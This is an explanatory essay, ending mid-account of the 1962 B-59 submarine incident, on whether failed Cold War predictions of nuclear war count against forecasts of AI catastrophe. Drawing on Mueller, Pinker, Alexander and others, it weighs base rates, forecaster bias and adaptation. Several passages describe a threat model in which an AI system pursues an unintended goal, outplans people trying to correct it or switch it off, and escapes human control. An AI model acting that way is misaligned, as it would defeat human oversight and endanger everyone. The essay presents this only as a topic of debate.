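# Do failed Cold War predictions of nuclear war count against predictions of AI catastrophe?

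## The nuclear forecasts, the AI forecasts and the idea of a reference class

During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and aimed most of them at each other. Many eminent people, including physicists who had helped to make the first atomic bombs, predicted nuclear war or the end of civilization. Neither happened, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some of the best-known AI researchers now similarly warn that their own field could cause human extinction, which raises the question of whether the failed nuclear predictions count against the AI ones.

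People who answer yes usually reason from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to help estimate its probability. Suppose a builder promises to finish a town's new library in eighteen months. A councillor could check the promise by studying the drawings, the ground and the builder's schedule, or she could look up the last twenty public buildings in the county and count how many opened late. If fifteen did, the base rate of lateness (the share of cases in the reference class in which the event happened) is 75 percent. If she knows nothing else about the library, she might reasonably hold a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 75 percent that it will open late. She starts from the base rate rather than the builder's promise, and can lower her credence if she learns that the site is easy to build on and that this builder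 finished his last four jobs on time.

The method is hard to apply because the library belongs to many classes at once. It is a public building, a library, a job by this builder and a project begun in a year of high steel prices, and each class may have its own base rate. The most similar projects are also the fewest, so the most relevant rate is often the least reliable. And if the councillor draws up her list from newspaper stories about delays, nearly every building on it will have opened late, because newspapers don't report on buildings that open on time.

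People discussing AI tend to conflate two reference classes. One consists of technologies, and its base rate is the share of them that did catastrophic harm. The other consists of predictions by serious people that something new would destroy civilization. The Cold War forecasts belong to the class of predictions. If they bear on AI, it is as evidence that intelligent people who study a frightening technology closely tend to overestimate the chance of disaster.

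That claim needs a count of hits and misses, and scoring a prediction depends on its exact wording. A forecast with a date fails if the event hasn't happened by then. A forecast with no date can only look worse as the years pass. A conditional forecast, such as one that predicts war if an arms race goes unchecked, is tested only if its condition is met. People who quote these predictions decades later often leave out the date or condition needed to score them.

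### Six nuclear forecasts

The political scientist John Mueller has collected such predictions for years, and five of the six in the table below appear in his *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018). Writers on AI often cite the sixth, which comes from Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists.

| Forecaster | Date | Event predicted | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists | November 1946 | Atomic bombs "will surely destroy our civilization" | None | "If war breaks out" |
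| Bertrand Russell | 1950 | Extinction, or a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government | End of the twentieth century | "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" |
| C. P. Snow | December 1960 | Some nuclear bombs going off | Ten years | No agreement to restrict nuclear arms |
| Herman Kahn | About 1960 | The world failing to live with the arms race | "Decades" | The arms race stays uncontrolled |
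| Hans Morgenthau | 1979 | Strategic nuclear war | None | None |
| Jonathan Schell | 1982 | A choice between annihilation and abolishing nuclear weapons | "Soon" | None |

Only Russell and Snow gave specific deadlines, and Morgenthau was the only one to predict nuclear war without stating a condition or an alternative.

The Emergency Committee, chaired by Einstein, introduced itself to the press in Princeton in November 1946 and announced a plan to raise a million dollars for public education. Its members included Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Linus Pauling, and almost all of them had worked on the American bomb programme, according to *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). The money was to spread six statements, which the Committee presented as plain facts. Princeton Alumni Weekly printed them in full that month in *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The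 first four were that atomic bombs would become cheap, plentiful and more destructive, that no military defence against them existed or would exist, that other nations could work out the secret for themselves, and that preparing for atomic war was futile. The fifth was the forecast that "If war breaks out", the combatants will use atomic bombs, and these "will surely destroy our civilization".

The Committee made its prediction conditional on war, but the economist Jeffrey Miron drops that condition when he uses the line against AI warnings. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, he says the Committee warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization" and adds that they have not. With the condition restored, the forecast describes what a war would do and leaves open whether one would come.

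How much the condition helps the Committee's case depends on what its members meant by "war". Taken literally, the forecast failed within four years. The United States went to war in Korea in 1950, soon fought Chinese troops there, and used no atomic bombs, although both it and the Soviet Union had them by then. The Committee surely meant a war in which great powers used atomic bombs on each other. No such war has happened, so on that reading nobody knows whether the fifth statement was true. The sixth statement is harder to defend. In it the Committee said there was "no solution" except international control of atomic energy and, eventually, the elimination of war. The world has achieved neither, yet civilization has lasted eighty years.

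Russell's forecast most deserves to be called "failed". Three days after the attack on Hiroshima, the philosopher began an article, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), which presented a choice between perishing and acquiring "some slight degree of common sense". He expected a war in which both sides would use the bomb to wipe out every large city, leaving the survivors in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. Five years later, he predicted that before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: the end of human life and perhaps of all life on the planet; a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population; or the unification of the world under one government with a monopoly of all major weapons.

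Writers disagree about when Russell published this passage. Mueller gives 1951, while UnHerd (2021) gives 1950 and identifies the essay as "The Future of Mankind". The 1950 date is right, because that essay is the third chapter of Russell's *Unpopular Essays* (1950), and the McMaster University library's copy of the book was published by Allen & Unwin in London in 1950. The 1951 date very probably comes from America, where Simon and Schuster published the New York edition that year (Hutchinson 2007, *Index to Russell's Unpopular Essays*). The Bertrand Russell Society's *Online Books and Articles* also lists a piece by Russell called "The Future of Man" in the *Atlantic Monthly* for March 1951. The one-year difference doesn't affect the argument, though the mistake suggests that people who quote the passage seldom check the book.

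The century ended and none of the three had happened. Russell had made an exception for something "quite unforeseeable", and UnHerd offers ten half-serious candidates, among them the collapse of Soviet communism, the cost of building a whole arsenal and the human habit of muddling through. The most substantial is deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would not accept. But Mueller notes that by 1955, five years after Russell wrote, Winston Churchill was already predicting that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror", so deterrence was hardly unforeseeable. The fall of the Soviet Union is a better candidate, but by then the two sides had already avoided war for four decades.

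Russell never called nuclear war certain, or even more likely than not. He named three possible outcomes without giving probabilities, and worked for the one he could bear. In the same essay, he proposed that the English-speaking nations gather allies until they were strong enough to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and he thought that a war fought soon might make peace secure. A year later he suggested a more peaceful route. According to *“The Next Half-Century,” pages 136-144* (2013), a summary of a chapter in his *New Hopes for a Changing World*, he hoped that a milder America and a softening Russia might negotiate a world government by the end of the century. His error was to think that his three outcomes were the only possible ones. He left out the one that occurred, in which rival states kept their bombs for fifty years and did not use them. The years without nuclear war did not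 change his mind. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he said that the Soviet leader's nerve had failed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that this had "allowed the world to live till the next crisis".

Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, made the forecast that abridgement has distorted most. In December 1960 he told American scientists, in a speech printed as "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", that either the nuclear powers would accept a restriction of nuclear armaments, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, or the arms race would speed up, more countries would join it, and within ten years at most some of the bombs would go off. He treated the explosions as certain only in the second case. He reasoned statistically that if enough states hold enough weapons, some will eventually explode through accident, folly or madness. Mueller leaves out the condition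 and reports that Snow called it a "certainty" that some nuclear weapons would explode within ten years, which turns the forecast into an unconditional one that proved false.

Mian and colleagues recount that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That was roughly the first step Snow had asked for, so a defender can say that his condition for disaster no longer held within three years. A critic can answer that arsenals kept growing through the 1960s because the treaty didn't limit them, and that China tested a bomb in 1964, as Snow had feared, so most of his second branch came true except for the explosions. Both readings are fair, and they put Snow's forecast somewhere between untested and wrong. The event he predicted was also far smaller than the others in the table. A few bombs going off, perhaps by accident, would have been a horror, but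 most of humanity would have survived.

Kahn, a strategist known for his detached, detailed analysis of nuclear war, is the most cautious of the six. Mueller quotes him as calling it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. This forecast allows for survival by luck, and it applies only if the arms race was uncontrolled, which is a matter of degree. Washington and Moscow agreed the test ban in 1963 and a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, but they also built so many warheads that the world's stockpile stood at about 50,000 by the early 1980s. Someone who thinks the treaties were mostly for show will count Kahn's forecast as wrong, while someone who thinks they restrained the competition can say that his condition was never quite met.

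Morgenthau, by contrast, made an unqualified forecast. He was the leading figure of the realist school, which explains world politics by the struggle of states for power. According to Mueller, he declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. He set no deadline, so the forecast is strictly still open, but in practice it has failed, because he expected a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

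Schell, whose widely read *The Fate of the Earth* appeared in 1982, hardly belongs on a list of failed doom forecasters. He thought humanity would soon have to choose. It would either "sink into the final coma" or, "as I trust and believe", wake up and rid the earth of nuclear weapons. He was wrong to expect disarmament, since Mian and colleagues counted about 10,000 operational and reserve warheads in 2021. His mistake was to think that the choice could not be put off, and Russell made the same mistake. Both men believed that the world could not go on for long with nuclear weapons in place and unused, but it has continued to do so since their deaths.

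These six were not alone. In a lecture broadcast by the BBC in October 1981, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey cited recent polls in which nearly half of British adults expected a nuclear war within their lifetime, and fewer than one in ten thought that they and their families would survive it. Even this forecast has not fully expired, because someone who was twenty in 1981 is now about sixty-five. Humphrey (1981), in *Four Minutes to Midnight*, also quoted President Carter's farewell address as warning that it was "now only a matter of time" before someone let the weapons loose. Carter had said that it *may* only be a matter of time. So hedged warnings were being repeated as certain ones from early on, in this case by someone who shared the alarm.

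### What people now forecast for AI

Here, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who predict one usually argue that developers do not know how to train a very capable system to do what they intend reliably, and that competition pushes them to build and release such systems anyway. If a system pursued some other goal and could outplan the people trying to correct it or switch it off, it might take over the resources people depend on and leave them dead or powerless.

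The most frequently quoted figure is from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI. Miron reports his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. This forecast has a deadline in the 2050s and is much more modest than most of the nuclear ones. If people are still here then, the outcome Hinton considered 80 to 90 percent likely will have happened. Similarly, if someone had said in 1950 that the chance of nuclear war by the year 2000 was 15 percent, nobody today would list that person among the failed prophets, and quite possibly nobody would remember the remark. Forecasts get into the collections because they use words like "surely", "certainty" and "ineluctably", and fifty years without nuclear war make that confidence look misplaced.

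Warnings without numbers are even harder to score. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories put AI risk and nuclear war on the same list of priorities. Miron describes this as equating the two, which is a stronger claim. Someone who thought AI had a one percent chance of causing extinction could sign the statement, since that chance is enough to justify making it a priority. The statement makes no prediction, so it cannot be scored as a failed one. It does show that the signatories think nuclear war is still a danger, whereas Mueller thinks history has shown the fear of it to be exaggerated.

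Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told Canadian members of parliament that nobody has a crystal ball, that AI researchers disagree, and that the scenarios range from wonderful to human extinction, according to the testimony on openparliament.ca. He concluded that governments have a duty to invest in finding out more and to avoid the catastrophic cases. Sceptics quote him too as one of the people predicting doom, but this is advice about how to act under uncertainty, and someone who thinks extinction improbable could agree with all of it.

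The most extreme of the AI forecasts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at almost every mental task) by anything like current methods, every human being will almost certainly die. This forecast is as confident as Morgenthau's, but its form is much closer to that of the Emergency Committee's fifth statement, because it says what is nearly certain to happen if a condition is met and gives no date. As long as nobody has built a superintelligence, a year without catastrophe does not test the forecast, just as a year without a great-power war did not test the committee's statement about such a war. Hinton's estimate has no such condition, so every year without catastrophe uses up part of its thirty-year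 period, although the early years will do little to change the mind of someone who expects the dangerous systems to arrive late in that period.

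## The case that the failed forecasts should lower credence in AI catastrophe

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI at the end of a series of failed alarms going back to the First World War. The first is a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of "everything we call life" was close, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a worse war than the last. Mueller's list continues with Morgenthau and Schell. When the Cold War ended, Mueller says, the alarmists moved on to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and "were left with AI" as those threats faded.

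Mueller argues against the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. He doesn't say whose claim it is, but it closely matches a post that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote earlier that month. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", so Mueller's version leaves out the "greater than". A few lines after this correct quotation, Shendruk misstates the deadline as 2030.

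Mueller thinks today's alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau, who said that nothing could prevent nuclear war. If people are still here in ten years, Mueller says, those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can claim they were "90 percent right". He is correct that ten years without a catastrophe cannot refute such a forecast, but they would count slightly against it. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.1 percent would have given that outcome a probability of 99.9 percent instead of 90, so the evidence would favour the sceptic's forecast by a factor of about 1.1.

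The complaint is also a problem for Mueller's argument, because the failures of people who called nuclear war inevitable don't obviously count against people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent. To apply the Cold War record to AI, Mueller needs some reason to think that even hedged forecasts tend to be too high, so that a forecast of 10 percent should be 1 percent or less.

The failed forecasts of nuclear war could lower credence in AI catastrophe for two different reasons, which writers who cite the nuclear record usually treat as one. The forecasters may have exaggerated the danger, or the danger may have been real and people averted it. Suppose a harbour master warns every autumn that winter storms will sink the fishing fleet, and in forty years no boat goes down. If he exaggerates, the town should discount his next warning too, even if it is about fire. But if the storms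 are as bad as he says, and the fleet survived because the town built a breakwater and the crews learned when to stay in port, then there is nothing wrong with his judgement, and the town has learned that it can protect itself against storms.

The argument about forecasters is a reason to give less weight to the alarm of people who study AI. If it succeeds, the listener should only return to the credence she would have had without their warning. The argument about the world is that people adapt to dangerous technologies and restrain them, which would make catastrophe less likely even if every forecaster were unbiased.

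### Why forecasters might exaggerate

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the argument about forecasters most fully in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He grants that a probabilistic forecast can never be refuted just because the event doesn't happen. But Mueller collected more than seventy false predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades, and Pinker takes that number as a sign that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people". The spread of deadlines matters because seventy forecasts of war by 1970 would all be right or all be wrong.

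The inference is weaker than it looks. Mueller collected predictions that had failed, so his list can't show what share of all predictions did. And because no nuclear war happened, every mistaken forecast on the subject had to be a forecast of war, so the fact that all the errors point the same way is not evidence of bias. Bias would show in how confident the forecasters were and how many of their equally informed colleagues disagreed with them.

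Pinker's side can point to a forecast by Russell that is much more overconfident than the one he made in 1950. Reason magazine's *Don't Pause AI Research* (2023) quotes him telling *Playboy* in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct before the end of the century. Speaking "as a mathematician", he put the odds at "about three to one against survival". As Reason quotes it, the forecast is unconditional and gives both a probability and a deadline. The magazine lists it with failed predictions of mass famine and of the loss of most animal species, and concludes that people should take fears of AI with "a grain of salt".

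The forecast by Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister on Mueller's list, helps the case even more, although it was about aircraft. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Ben Landau-Taylor, Palladium, 2026) quotes more of his speech, from a parliamentary debate of 1932. Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would do more than any other force to bring this about. According to Landau-Taylor, the war that began seven years later killed around seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. The Emergency Committee's statement about what an atomic war would do has never been tested, but Baldwin's about an air war was, and he was wrong. His example suggests that clever people can overrate the effects of a new weapon as well as the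 chance that someone will use it. Still, he and others foresaw the bombing of cities, and the war killed so many people that his warning was hardly a false alarm.

In a newspaper essay adapted from his book, Pinker blames two biases and an incentive for forecasters' tendency to overpredict disaster. People think a disaster is more likely when they can easily picture it or imagine many ways it could happen, which psychologists call the availability bias, and they give bad news more weight than good. The incentive is prestige, since commentators look serious and responsible when they predict disaster and naive when they stay calm. For very rare events there is little data to correct any of this, so Pinker thinks a stated probability mostly reflects how the speaker feels. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of his quarrel with a blogger, quotes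 him calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

Pinker's favourite example is the Y2K bug. Old programs stored the year as two digits, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 planes would crash, power plants would melt down and missiles would launch. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. The repairers credited their work, but Pinker replies that many countries and small businesses had made no repairs and had no trouble either. That comparison makes Y2K a convincing false alarm, but the nuclear case has no equivalent. There was no second Cold War in which nobody signed treaties or installed a hotline, so nobody can check whether those precautions were needed.

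### From "possible in principle" to "soon"

Pinker explains why one person might be too alarmed, and Landau-Taylor explains how alarm spreads to millions. He thinks such widespread alarm is fairly new. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. Popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization began after the First World War, and after 1945 people began to expect a particular technology to do it within their lifetimes.

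In Landau-Taylor's account, an apocalyptic scare begins when intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if taken to its extreme. They are usually right, within their assumptions. For example, radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. The arguments for this are looser, but careful authors state their assumptions and call it one possible scenario, so events never prove them wrong. Activists, journalists and novelists then repeat the story and cite the experts, but drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, even though no one has refuted the arguments. Landau-Taylor thinks the error is the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon", which he says every one of these scares has made without justification.

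He thinks the nuclear fears followed this course three times. People first believed that the blasts alone would end civilization. After Szilard popularized the idea of a cobalt bomb in 1950, they feared fallout that would sterilize the planet. In the 1980s they feared nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail. Landau-Taylor says the models behind nuclear winter have held up badly, because smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than predicted. Climate scientists who work on the question still defend those models. The decades without nuclear war can't settle this dispute, because they provide no evidence about what a nuclear war would do to the weather.

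With AI, he says, careful authors still attach caveats to their forecasts. He cites *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. After readers took the title as a date for the apocalypse, the authors added a note about their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental work). The note said that 2027 was only their single most likely year and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

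Sceptics have dropped the caveat too. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) summarizes the ending in which an AI kills almost everyone, then remarks that the authors' most likely year is "about six weeks from now". But they had named 2027 as the most likely year for the technology to arrive, and in the passage Pinker himself quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

Landau-Taylor's account is a weak reason to disbelieve any particular warning, because a true warning would spread in much the same way. It too would begin with a few specialists, reach the public through a vivid story and lose its qualifications on the way. The pattern can explain why a belief is popular when the arguments for it are bad, but someone must first show that they are bad. Landau-Taylor largely accepts this and treats the plausibility of any given scenario as a separate question.

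The leap to "soon" is also easier to check for AI than it was for cobalt bombs, which no one ever built. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that in 2022 language models could not reliably add one trophy to two. By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This progress doesn't show that catastrophe is close, but it gives people who expect very capable AI soon some evidence for their view.

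Ben Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) says that groups have long announced the end of the world, but that computers have given their predictions "illusory objectivity". In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich used rough arithmetic to predict worldwide famine in the 1970s. Four years later, *The Limits to Growth* supported a similar message with a computer simulation, World3, whose charts made the prophecy look like science. Recht sees the same thing in AI forecasts that extend an exponential curve to human extinction. Drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that the use of numbers excludes people, because once a question looks technical, only technicians may discuss it.

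This has limited bearing on the nuclear record, because Recht's examples are population, resources and climate. Except for nuclear winter, the famous nuclear forecasts did not rely on computer models, and Russell appealed to mathematics without giving a calculation. He and Morgenthau were very confident without a simulation, so computers at most make an old habit of confident forecasting look more rigorous.

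### Adaptation and restraint

Miron states the argument about the world as a general rule that catastrophic predictions "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". Apart from the atomic bomb, his only real example is the automation scare of the 1960s, when people predicted mass unemployment but new industries emerged and living standards rose. The rest of his list consists of people who made the opposite mistake and expected too little of a new technology. Ken Olsen, who founded a computer company, saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll thought that online commerce would never work, and in 2007 Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said the iPhone had no chance of gaining a large market share. If these are the relevant precedents for AI, they are a reason to be wary of people who say it won't amount to much.

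Alexander uses Pinker's own record in the same way. He says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that the models would get much better, and quotes him as saying in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The reply is partly fair, because anyone who trusts alarmed forecasters less because their forecasts failed should treat doubters the same way. But Pinker was wrong about AI's abilities, and someone can underestimate those and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

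Mueller's evidence for restraint is the end of the Cold War. The Soviet occupation of eastern Europe, the division of Germany, the arms race and the contest between communism and capitalism had looked like permanent causes of war, but all of them were over by the early 1990s "with scarcely a shot being fired". Hardly anyone on his list saw this coming. He thinks it bears out a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. But it only shows that a political conflict ended. The weapons remained, and nine states now have them.

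Pinker has better evidence that people restrained the technology itself. He wrote that by 2018 the world had cut its nuclear stockpiles by 85 percent and every country except North Korea had stopped testing. He added that seventy-two years had passed without a nuclear attack, and that nuclear terrorism had never happened even though experts had been predicting it for forty years.

A sceptic who argues both that the forecasters exaggerated the danger and that people managed to restrain it has to be careful, because both arguments rely on the same decades without nuclear war. If the danger in 1960 was as great as Snow and Kahn believed, and treaties and calm judgment reduced it, then the forecasters judged it well and their record is no reason to discount warnings about AI. If the danger was always small, they did exaggerate, but there was little to restrain, so the long peace is weak evidence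 of how people cope with a serious threat. The truth is probably some of each, but the more of the peace a sceptic attributes to restraint, the less it supports the claim that the forecasters exaggerated.

### Where the sceptics disagree

Pinker takes the nuclear danger more seriously than Mueller does. In his 2018 essay, he calls nuclear war and climate change "real and nowhere near being solved" but puts annihilation by AI in the same class as the Y2K bug. He thinks both nuclear war and climate change can be solved. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) again names nuclear war among the threats that worry him and dismisses the idea of "AI turning us into paper clips".

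Pinker thinks the danger of nuclear war was real but the forecasts were inflated. He can therefore use the nuclear record to argue that people who warn about AI probably overstate the odds, but not that AI is harmless. To show that AI catastrophe is a delusion, he needs arguments about AI itself. He says that people who fear a power-hungry machine confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, which evolution gave to humans and which a designed mind needn't have. He also finds it absurd that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything without testing it. Whether or not these arguments are right, their strength doesn't depend on the failed nuclear forecasts.

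Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm. In his account, fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of a mushroom cloud helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. People who decide that humanity is finished may also stop trying to save it. These harms are a good reason to be careful about what one says in public, but they are not evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

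Pinker is still concerned about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", but the headline describes the dangers of AI as real. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that, by the company's own account, could escape human control. Nate Soares, who expects such AI to kill everyone, also signed it. Pinker could sign without sharing that expectation because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic and doesn't endorse it.

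Landau-Taylor draws the mildest conclusion. He thinks the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilization, but he accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He treats the failed forecasts only as a reason to demand more thorough arguments. Because the public is so drawn to stories of doom, he says, nobody should believe one until its author has argued for every step.

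Recht's conclusion hardly supports the sceptics' case. He describes AI forecasts as "design documents", drawn from what engineers and executives say they intend to build with trillions of dollars. Nobody was trying to cause the famine Ehrlich predicted. If companies are trying to bring about what the AI forecasters describe, those forecasts are more likely to come true than Ehrlich's were, and his failure is a poor guide to how they will turn out. Recht also says the companies want a "machine god" that will either kill people or keep them as pets. He gives no evidence that any of them wants it to kill people, but his point about money and intent doesn't depend on that. He ends by saying that what the technologists want should frighten us.

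### The argument in numbered premises

The strongest version of the case is the most modest one, which holds that the failed forecasts of nuclear war should leave a person's credence in AI catastrophe somewhat lower than the warnings about AI alone would make it. Each premise is followed by critics' objection to it.

1. Many well-informed people confidently forecast nuclear war or the end of civilization, and their forecasts failed. (Critics say that collectors picked out the failures and cut the conditions.)
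2. The forecasts failed mostly because the forecasters overrated the danger, and only a little because the world was lucky. (Critics point to near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear war and did not, and ask how much anyone can learn from a single Cold War.)
3. The biases and rewards that inflated their alarm act just as strongly on the people who now warn about AI. (Critics say that the people who build a technology know more about it than the philosophers and novelists who fill the nuclear lists.)
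4. So a warning about AI deserves less weight than the standing of the person who gives it would suggest.
5. People also survived the nuclear age by adapting to the weapons and restraining their use. (Critics answer that frightened people did much of the restraining, so that the alarm was part of what worked.)
6. People will be able to adapt to AI and restrain it in similar ways. (Critics say that a bomb waits for someone to decide to use it, while an AI system may act by itself, and that the danger from AI grows as the systems improve.)
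7. So credence in AI catastrophe should be lower than it would be without the nuclear record.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the argument about forecasters, and premises 5 and 6 make up the argument about the world. Either argument can support the conclusion if the other fails. Someone who thinks the nuclear record is irrelevant can accept every claim made here about the Cold War and reject only premises 3 and 6, the two that apply those claims to AI.

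## The case that the nuclear record is irrelevant, or is itself a warning

Critics of the sceptics' argument fall into two camps. One holds that failed forecasts of nuclear war have almost no bearing on AI. The other thinks they do have a bearing, but that sceptics draw the wrong lesson from them. It argues that the world came close to nuclear war and escaped partly through luck and partly through effort, so the outcome should worry people more than it comforts them.

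### Coffee and chain reactions

In a 2024 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a past false alarm is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. He was answering someone on social media who had concluded that AI would turn out to be safe because people had once been afraid of coffee too. Alexander compared this to reasoning that AI must be a kind of fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish. He said people kept offering him the same argument, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee, and he always replied that people had also feared things that did happen. Some predictions of mass death came true, as with the Second World War and AIDS, and people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done enormous harm. One false alarm therefore can't show whether people more often worry too much or too little.

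Alexander then found the same mistake on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it shows only that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible. That refutes only people who are completely certain, and few people are. Someone who doubts that he will win the lottery has no reason to change his mind when he hears that a stranger won.

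These points answer the coffee example, but Pinker's argument is harder to dismiss. He has more than seventy forecasts where the thread had one, they concern a technology that really could kill hundreds of millions of people, and he gives reasons why forecasters might be biased towards alarm. Alexander answers arguments of this kind by saying that for every bias towards panic, someone can name a bias towards ignoring danger. He says that anyone who wants to use false alarms as a rule of thumb must first show that they outnumber ignored dangers. He admits that hardly anyone has done this, and that requiring it would end most public argument. He adds that an example provides almost no evidence if the person offering it went looking for it.

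Alexander had made a related point a year earlier in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. The base rate of extinction is about zero if someone counts a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed humanity, but about 100 percent if they count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out. People who argue about AI risk online call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Neither figure deserves much trust, since no earlier invention could pursue a goal of its own and no early humans designed the species that replaced them. Alexander concludes that choosing a base rate takes as much argument as thinking about AI directly.

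That is a good reason to give the nuclear record little weight, but not quite a reason to ignore it. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the people warning about AI reason as the nuclear forecasters did, and from similar evidence.

### What an outsider can use

If base rates can't settle the question, a sceptic has to explain why developers will be able to make very capable systems do what they intend, or why people could still correct a system that pursued something else. *Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post on how to answer people who dismiss AI risk, grants that the failure of past doomsday prophets is a valid but weak argument. It calls the argument a heuristic for people who don't know any better, and urges them to examine the evidence.

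But many people couldn't judge the evidence even if they examined it. Suppose a surveyor tells a homeowner that her chimney will fall within five years. She knows nothing about mortar, so she asks about the last twenty chimneys he condemned more than five years ago, and learns that all are still standing. She would be foolish to ignore that. If he then takes her up a ladder and shows her a crack wide enough for her hand, his record matters less, because she can now judge part of the case for herself.

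Most voters and ministers can judge only part of the case for AI catastrophe. They can see that AI systems have improved quickly, but they can't tell whether current training methods will produce systems that obey. It is reasonable for them to discount the warnings somewhat because of past false alarms, but they should do so less as they come to understand more. Pinker might reply that many of the nuclear forecasters had also studied their subject closely and were still wrong. If so, even a specialist who finds the case for AI catastrophe convincing should allow that she may have missed something, as Russell did when he listed three possible futures and left out the one that happened.

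### The submarine B-59

Those who see the nuclear record as a warning dispute the sceptics' account of it. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London research institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by departing from protocol. The two most famous incidents took place on a Soviet submarine in 1962 and in a Soviet command centre in 1983.

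In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba and blockaded the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines were already on their way there. Each carried one nuclear torpedo without the US Navy's knowledge, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. Lewis and colleagues say each carried three. Each warhead had a yield of 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb.

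By 27 October American ships and aircraft had found one of the submarines, B-59, and were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Its batteries were almost flat, the engine room had reached 60°C, and men were fainting in the heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, who led a team of radio eavesdroppers on board, says in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that it was like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. Some of the explosions were probably closer than the American commanders intended. According to a press report posted by the National Security Archive, John Peterson, a lieutenant on the nearest destroyer, said forty years later that his crew resented having only practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the grenades had sunk close to the hull.

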